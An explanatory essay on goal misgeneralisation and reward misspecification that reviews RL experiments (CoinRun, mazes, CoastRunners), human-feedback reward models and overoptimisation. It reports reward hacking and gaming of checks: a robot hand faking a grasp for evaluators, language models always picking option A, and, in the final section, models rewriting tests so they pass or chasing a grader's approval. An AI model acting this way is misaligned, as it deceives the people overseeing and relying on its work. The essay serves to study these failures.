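Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. They used CoinRun, the platform game in which programs learned to run to the right. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

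The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels varied a great deal, which taught the agents to cope with new obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The same thing happened in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

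In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its position. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted, because the training was consistent with seeking either yellow things or lines.

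The last task rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

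A strategy that works in some conditions, such as hoarding keys when they are scarce, can fail in others, and an agent can create those other conditions itself. In a game devised by Shah and colleagues, agents earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Some agents were trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had already experienced play without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

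### One agent, two rules

The CoinRun agents had two parts, which shared most of one network. The policy chose the actions, and the value estimate predicted how much reward was still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the value estimate predicted.

Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimate across 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The estimate evidently depended on where the coin used to be.

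The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued right through it every time. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent acting on that estimate would have stayed there or turned back. The policy was following something like "move right", while the value estimate tracked something like "be at the wall". In effect, the two parts of the agent had learned different distinctions, both of which had worked perfectly in training.

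Reaching the coin had always ended the level, so neither part had any training on what to do next. Still, anyone who inspected the value estimate to find out the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

### Counting accidental coins

Agents that run right still pick up many coins on the way. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, which might suggest that it had partly learned to go for coins. But a trivial program that switched at random between three rightward moves got 55.50 percent. The agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and holes. (Their own method, ACE, reached 71.70 percent.)

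Another way to check is to make the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues found that their agent, trained with a different algorithm, scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see them would, so the coin may have had a slight influence. A success rate on moved coins means little without the rate for an agent that can't see them.

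### How many conflict cases are enough?

Langosco and colleagues sharply reduced goal misgeneralisation by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, and randomising its position in more levels reduced misgeneralisation further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level. Their agents then went for coins anywhere in the level, even far from where coins had appeared in training.

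Surprisingly, 2 percent was enough. If a policy that always runs right gets about half of the moved coins, it misses the coin in only about 1 percent of training levels, so training had to respond to a very small difference in average reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that such a small difference may not be enough for training to rule out the rival goal. Suppose each level's reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are conflict cases. A policy that pursues the rival goal is optimal on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each conflict case, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops at some policy within a distance ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the rival goal, and it could then fail on nearly every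 level in a test made up of conflict cases. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it assumes nothing about which goals are easier to learn.

They also trained agents in three small grid worlds, varying the share of conflict cases from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of them, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents misgeneralised until about 10 percent of the levels were conflict cases. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough to prevent this, so the 2 percent from CoinRun isn't a general threshold.

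Where the conflict cases lie also affects what the agent learns. In the original cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though "go to the corner" no longer worked perfectly in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to use rare conflict cases more efficiently. An agent's regret on a level is how far its score falls short of the best possible, and their methods train mostly on levels with high regret. If an agent heads for the corner and misses the cheese, that level comes up more often. When 1 percent of levels were conflict cases, this corrected the corner-seeking agents, which ordinary training had failed to do. But the methods need a way to produce conflict cases, a reward that is correct on them, and a value for the best possible score.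 In the keys-and-chests task, one version estimated that score from the agent's own past results and did worse than ordinary training.

### Red, green and yellow

The yellow-gem result looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test this. They noticed that the original software shrank the images before passing them to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and simplified the maze, and most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

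The next test replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, although their training had differed only in the random seed. A preference for yellow can't explain this, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

Their explanation is that an agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green grid can treat a green line as its training target, but one that relies on the red grid may barely detect it. On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the explanation is good but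 incomplete.

Hardly anyone would have proposed "bright in the green channel" as a rival goal. In all these experiments, researchers choose a rival they can name and build a test that separates it from the intended goal. The agent may be following a third rule that predicts the same behaviour as their rival in that test. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a plausible rival exists.

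Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on a much wider range of choices. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

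Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest. The yellow gem result suggested the opposite, so general claims about colour and shape seem unreliable. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much its preferences depended on its random seed.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. The proposed explanation is roughly that each feature has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a certain total. Suppose that total is 2 and features share each increase equally. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, it already values that object at 1 because of "cross", so "black" and "cross" gain only 0.5 each. A red cross is now worth 2.5 and a black cross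 2, so the agent would prefer the red one even though its latest training never rewarded red.

The full model also allows some features to gain value faster than others and to affect each other. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

### How an early lead grows

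When two goals earn exactly the same reward, the one that starts ahead can crowd out the other. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show this for a simplified learner that picks one of several fixed policies at random. It chooses policy i with probability

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j),

where training adjusts the numbers η. If r_i is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is the average over the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes η_i at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄). Policies with less than the maximum reward r* die out. For two policies that both earn r*, the gap between η_i and η_j changes at the rate

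(w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄).

This is positive if policy i is ahead, so its lead keeps growing as long as some worse policy remains in the mixture.

For example, suppose an agent starts out fetching the coin 20 percent of the time, running right 30 percent and blundering about 50 percent. Fetching the coin and running right always earn a reward of 1, and blundering earns 0. By the time blundering has fallen to 1 percent, running right has risen to 82 percent and fetching the coin has dropped to 17 percent, even though it never failed. A rule that is simpler to learn would often get this kind of head start. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so the calculation describes only part of what happens in training and can't predict the outcome by itself.

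Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that behaves much like this mixture. They put the label "A" or "B" in front of multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. The resulting model answered like Alice about half the time and like Bob the other half, and it was right on 40 percent of questions under either label.

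Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only under label A. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose to 63 percent under label A and fell to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. Training under label B instead had the opposite effect. In a similar experiment with years as labels, training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the results for each of those years but left accuracy at zero for 2027. The experiment's design made this inevitable, because none of the planted characters ever answered a question from 2027. These experiments show that better results in training can come with worse results elsewhere, but because the researchers planted the behaviours, we can't infer from them how often this would happen naturally.

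### Always option A

Language models can misgeneralise from a handful of examples, without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten sample conversations about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But its first reply when asked to evaluate 6 + 2 was "What's 6?" The instructions had told it to give the answer once it had all the values, but it followed the examples' pattern of asking at least one question.

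In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) made a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, then trained models from three families on them by reinforcement learning. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

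After training, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82 to 31 percent on 135 new problems with the options shuffled, and its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 percent. On the same problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, about the same as guessing. Larger Qwen models mostly kept answering correctly after the same training.

Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. In one case, a model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, but answered A instead of D, the correct option. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. A program checked whether the final number in the reasoning was correct, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table shows how often Qwen models of different sizes reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option.

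| Model size (billions of weights) | Judge, after training with shuffled options | Judge, after training with A always correct | Number check, after training with A always correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% |
| 7 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% |
| 14 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

The two measures differ widely for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both are high for the middle sizes. The smallest model probably solved too few problems for the split to show up often, and the largest ones rarely took the shortcut. The order of training may also have encouraged the shortcut, because models had to answer with a letter alone in the first stage. A model that needed to write out its working couldn't solve many problems that way, but it could always choose A.

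The habit of choosing option A carried over to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion Qwen model chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single question put to a small model, but swapping the options shows that position, rather than a preference for killing, was responsible for the choice.

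Another 200 training steps with shuffled options only partly undid the damage. The same model still chose the killing career 70 percent of the time when it was option A, and in two of its three training runs, it still chose A on about 84 percent of the general-knowledge questions. Some other models recovered well on the maths problems.

Someone would probably notice if every correct answer were option A. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a harder example to spot, in which an agent is trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code works or what a human engineer would say about it. The two predictions match on every training example and differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

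## What happens when the reward is itself a distinguishing rule?

If an agent is rewarded when an engineer approves its code, the reward is misspecified, because code that fools the engineer also earns approval. The agent can learn exactly what earns approval and still write code that doesn't work.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent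 higher on average than human players.

Among people who are trying to finish, points probably separate good racers from bad ones. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for steps towards a distant goal. Some shaping rewards, called potential-based, can't go wrong like this. They assign every spot on the course a number Φ, such as the percentage of the course behind it, and moving from spot s to spot s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that circles the lagoon would lose as much as it gains, so each full circle would earn nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners give points again every time around.

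### A hand in front of the camera

Many goals are harder to write down than winning a boat race. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a network to learn the reward from people's judgements instead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. The agent begins by acting at random. Occasionally, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system trains a network to find the reward function that best explains these choices, and uses reinforcement learning to train the agent on that reward. It then selects more pairs of clips for comparison, mostly those where its prediction of the better clip is least certain.

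A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task, which produced a less elegant backflip.

In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward network may have learned the human evaluators' preferences correctly, because they did prefer these clips. They were judging a grasp by how it looked from one angle, which works well for a robot that is really trying to grasp something. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

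### States that a classifier wrongly accepts

A robot can also get its reward from a classifier that recognises success. The user provides pictures of the finished task, a network learns to tell these from pictures of failure, and the robot's reward depends on the probability of success the network assigns to the camera image. The source of the failure pictures matters a great deal.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared two sources of failure examples for the classifier. In the simpler method, the failures came from a robot moving at random, and the classifier stayed fixed afterwards. A trained robot does things a random one never would, so it can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier wrongly accepts some of them. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the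 fixed classifier, it ended an average of 2.71 metres from the goal in one version of the task and 3.93 metres in another, where it finished farther away than it started.

Their own method keeps retraining the classifier, using the states the robot currently visits as examples of failure. If the robot finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state soon appears among the failures and its score drops. With this method, the four-legged robot ended about 0.6 metres from the goal in both versions.

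It may seem odd that this works, because a robot that really succeeds will have its successes labelled as failures too. Suppose a certain kind of state makes up a share a of the success pictures and a share b of the robot's own states. If a plain classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its best estimate of the probability of success for that kind of state is

a / (a + b).

A false success never appears in the user's pictures, so *a* is zero and the estimate falls to zero. If a real success makes up 10 percent of both sets, the estimate settles at one half, and the robot still does better by succeeding. But *a* is also zero for a real success that looks unlike all of the user's pictures. The method corrects a category that is too broad by shrinking it towards the examples, so it needs examples of every kind of success.

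In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) therefore also had a person answer questions. They gave a real robot arm 80 pictures of success for each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book in any empty slot on a shelf. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Robot's states as failures | Questions to a person | Both |
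| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to measure the middling percentages precisely, but the gap between the outer columns is clear. The robot needed only 25 to 75 answers per task, over 6,200 to 25,000 training steps. At regular intervals, it showed the person the state it had reached since the last question that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. Singh and colleagues found that the common approach of asking about the states where the classifier was least certain didn't work very well. If a robot is trying to reach highly rated states, the harmful mistakes are the failures that the classifier rates highly. The robot's search finds these conflict cases, and the person labels them.

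### Telling the expert from the learner

Retraining a classifier against the agent can cause a different problem once the agent becomes good at the task. In adversarial imitation, a network called a discriminator learns to tell a human expert's behaviour from the agent's. If D(s) is the probability it gives that the expert produced a state s, the agent's reward is

−ln(1 − D(s)).

The reward is 0.69 when the discriminator assigns a probability of 50 percent to the behaviour being the expert's (D = 0.5), and 4.6 when it assigns 99 percent. This probability doesn't measure how well the task was done.

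At first this makes little difference, because the expert lifts the block and the agent doesn't. But as the agent learns to lift the block, lifting no longer distinguishes the two, and the discriminator has to rely on the remaining differences. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2019) found this in a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a red cube. Training went well with the cube alone but failed when they put two more blocks on the table. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 human demonstrations.

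They checked this in two ways. The discriminator classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's. The agent also learned much better when its attempts started with the blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use starting positions to tell attempts from demonstrations.

The agent couldn't exploit the discriminator's rule, because it didn't control where the blocks started. But its reward no longer depended on whether it lifted the cube. So a distinguishing rule can be useless as a reward even if the agent never finds a way to exploit it.

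Żołna and colleagues' solution uses the first ten frames of each recording, before the expert or the agent has done anything. Any difference between the expert's early frames and the agent's must be irrelevant to the task, so the researchers penalised the discriminator whenever it could tell them apart. The agent scored about 180 out of 200 with this penalty and about 30 without it. The method doesn't require a list of irrelevant features, but somebody has to know that the early frames contain nothing relevant.

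### How comparisons become a score

Developers of language models use much the same method as in the backflip experiment. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of posts on the website Reddit, in three steps:

- Collect comparisons. Several models each summarise a post, and people choose the better of two summaries. The researchers gathered about 65,000 of these choices.
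- Train the reward model. A network takes a post x and a summary y and returns a number, r(x, y).
- Train the policy, which here is the language model that writes the summaries, to get high scores from the reward model.

The second step uses a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If y₁ is the summary that the person preferred and y₂ is the other one, the reward model's probability for the person's choice is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training loss is

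−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training strongly raises its score relative to the other's.

This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to the score of every summary of a post would leave the loss unchanged. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a reward model therefore learns how to rank two responses, not what makes a response good in absolute terms.

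The comparisons also cover only the kinds of summary that a model happened to write. They correspond to Armstrong's environment E. Within E, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly distinguishes better from worse summaries perfectly, but the loss doesn't directly constrain the score it gives a summary unlike any in the comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to keep the policy near familiar summaries by subtracting a penalty from the reward,

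c ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy writes summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original one does, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become 100 times more likely than it was originally loses 4.6c points.

With moderate optimisation, the method worked well. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those written by the original posters 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

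The researchers then weakened the penalty to see what happened when they optimised harder against an earlier version of the reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It also happened with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a human summary, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

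Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute overoptimisation to a change in the policy's responses. During training, these stop resembling the responses the reward model was trained on, and the reward model becomes inaccurate. They retrain it on the old comparisons but give more weight to responses the current policy is likely to write. This needs no new labels, but it can't add information about kinds of response that are missing from the old comparisons.

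### Reading an overoptimisation curve

Measuring overoptimisation carefully would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which they treated as the true measure of quality.

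They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the responses that the new policy gives. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

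best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

This example uses a best-of-n curve with invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The gold score is in standard deviations above the original policy's average.

| Responses to choose from (n) | Divergence | d | Gold score |
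| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten responses. The gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, which here would take 24 million responses. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout this range. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would be twice as high and occur at twice the distance.

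With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. But the distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons did better, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat guessing. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A penalty like the one that Stiennon and colleagues used had the same effect as stopping early: it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their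 training settings.)

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces responses outside the proxy's training distribution, because small, independent errors in the proxy would only slow the score's rise. Suppose developers collected new comparisons and retrained the proxy k times, so that each stage covered only a k-th of the distance d. Gao and colleagues calculated that the final gold score would be higher by βd ln k if α and β stayed the same each time, but they did not test this prediction. Retraining the proxy in this way is the language-model counterpart of feeding a robot's own states back to its classifier.

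The gold model is a stand-in too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to the proxy was the right answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the right answer's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

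### How much do more comparisons help?

The models in that study are now old and small, and it found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. This peak grew with M, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M).

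√(ln M) grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.53 to 3.55. To raise it by the same amount again, developers would need about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the formula still held at that size.

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others, so no method of using it can beat the best of those 2M. Limiting the divergence to K gives another bound of the same kind. Together they are

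gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The model also suggests how hard to optimise: the divergence K should grow in step with ln M. With less optimisation, developers leave some of the possible improvement unused, and with more, they risk overoptimisation.

The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but a reward model's purpose is to generalise to new responses, so it is surprising that the formula fits so well. For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, but a plain ln M accounted for 99.0 percent, too close to show which was right. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a method that reweights existing responses. They didn't use human labels or train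 a policy with reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know whether the formula holds for the way developers usually train their models.

### Right about 99.8 percent of pairs

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of responses that it ranks in the right order. A very accurate reward model can still give a bad response the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses to a prompt, putting the worst one first and the other 999 in perfect order. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.8 percent. A system that uses it to pick the best of 10 responses, drawn at random from the 1,000, will pick the worst of the 1,000 one time in a hundred, but a system that uses it to pick from all 1,000 will pick that response every time.

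Now suppose another reward model ranks the best response first and the other 999 in random order. Its pairwise accuracy is about 50 percent, close to chance, but using it to choose from all 1,000 always gives the best response.

Real reward models are less extreme. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimised Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, against various reward models and measured regret, which is how far the result fell short of what was possible. More accurate reward models generally led to less regret, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different amounts, so accuracy only roughly predicts how well the trained policy will do. It predicted this better for best-of-n than for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper attributes the difference to best-of-n being more stable and staying closer to the original policy.

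Part of the problem is which pairs people use to measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks contain varied prompts and responses from many sources, whereas in training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. If these prompts and responses differ much from those in the benchmark, the reward model's benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

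The same paper argues that the variance of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, so best-of-n would choose the same answer with either. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. For the good answer, that difference is 0.005 with the first model and 0.5 with the second, so if nothing rescales the scores, the policy learns about 100 times more slowly from the first. A reward model that is less accurate but separates the answers more widely could therefore be better for training.

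### Longer answers

Some ranking mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can easily learn. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, and their larger reward model preferred the edited versions 82.8 percent of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1 percent). But when the improvement made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people. Better summaries that are also shorter are conflict cases for a rule that favours length, and the difference on them barely shows in the overall figures.

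The bias can be much smaller than this and still matter. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer, which has a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.01 for every word. If the answers in the comparisons are about 100 words long, with a standard deviation of 10, length almost never changes which answer wins, and the reward model ranks about 97 percent of pairs correctly. But a policy can gain 5 points by adding 500 words of padding, the same as it would gain from a five standard deviation improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, their optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

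Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether length explained their trained models' success, since the models wrote longer summaries than people did. After they corrected for length, people's preference for the larger model's summaries over the human ones fell by about 5 points, to around 65 percent, so length didn't account for most of the improvement.

Oprea and Bâra studied similar biases in 2026, using a public collection of conversations in which people had chosen the better of two replies. They trained reward models based on ten language models. With the text alone, none reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then gave the models four measurements of each reply: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how similar it was to the prompt. The best score rose to 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, but combinations influenced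 the rankings.

Oprea and Bâra count this as an improvement, and it does predict people's choices better. But people may choose a reply partly because it is longer or more polite, just as they chose the clips of the hand in front of the camera. A reward model that learns this from their choices becomes more accurate, but it also gives a policy trained on it more reward for long, polite replies, whether or not they are good.

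## When a language model games its task, does it lack the concept or disregard it?

A language model that writes long, polite replies to score well with a reward model may not have learned that anyone would object. The same doubt arises when the "grader", researchers' term for any process that scores a model's outputs, is a program. Developers now train models on many tasks where a program can check the result, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. These programs usually check only the end result, so training reinforces an attempt that cheated as strongly as one that did the work, as Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains.

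Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the model changes the tests so that they always pass. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model lacks the intended category. It doesn't know that "repair the program" rules out changing the tests.
- The model has the category, but a distinction drives its behaviour. It could explain what the user wanted, yet it acts on a rule such as "the tests pass".
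- The model pursues the grader's approval as such. It tries to work out what the grader will reward, and here it expected a reward for passing tests.

These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Asked whether the user wanted this | When the grader's wishes change | In new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing category | Answers yes | Carries on as before | Makes the same mistake whether or not anything is scoring it |
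| "The tests pass" | Answers no | Still tries to make the tests pass | Cheats where it finds tests or something like them |
| Grader's approval | Answers no, unless it expects a reward for answering yes | Follows the new wishes | Does whatever it expects the grader to reward, including honest work |

Real models may not fit any row neatly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the current tendency to chase scores as "still somewhat incoherent". One model's behaviour could also have different causes in different tasks.

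### Wrong about happiness, or indifferent to it

AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses two imaginary AIs to separate misunderstanding a concept from not caring about it. During training, both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles. One cares about making people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness, which matched ours only while the AI was weak. Once it is powerful, it shuts each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other AI's kindness came from a balance of goals such as getting energy and memory, and never from pursuing happiness. With more power, it spends most of its resources on those other goals.

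Soares thinks "misgeneralisation" is a misleading name for both failures, but especially for the indifferent AI, whose behaviour wasn't based on a concept of happiness that it could extend wrongly. He compares this AI to humans, who invented condoms even though natural selection had favoured those of their ancestors who left more descendants. People hadn't misunderstood reproductive fitness, because they had never been trying to maximise it.

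The remedies differ too. The AI with the wrong concept needs one that matches ours even in extreme cases, while the indifferent AI needs to pursue one particular concept instead of a mixture of things that happened to produce kind behaviour in training.

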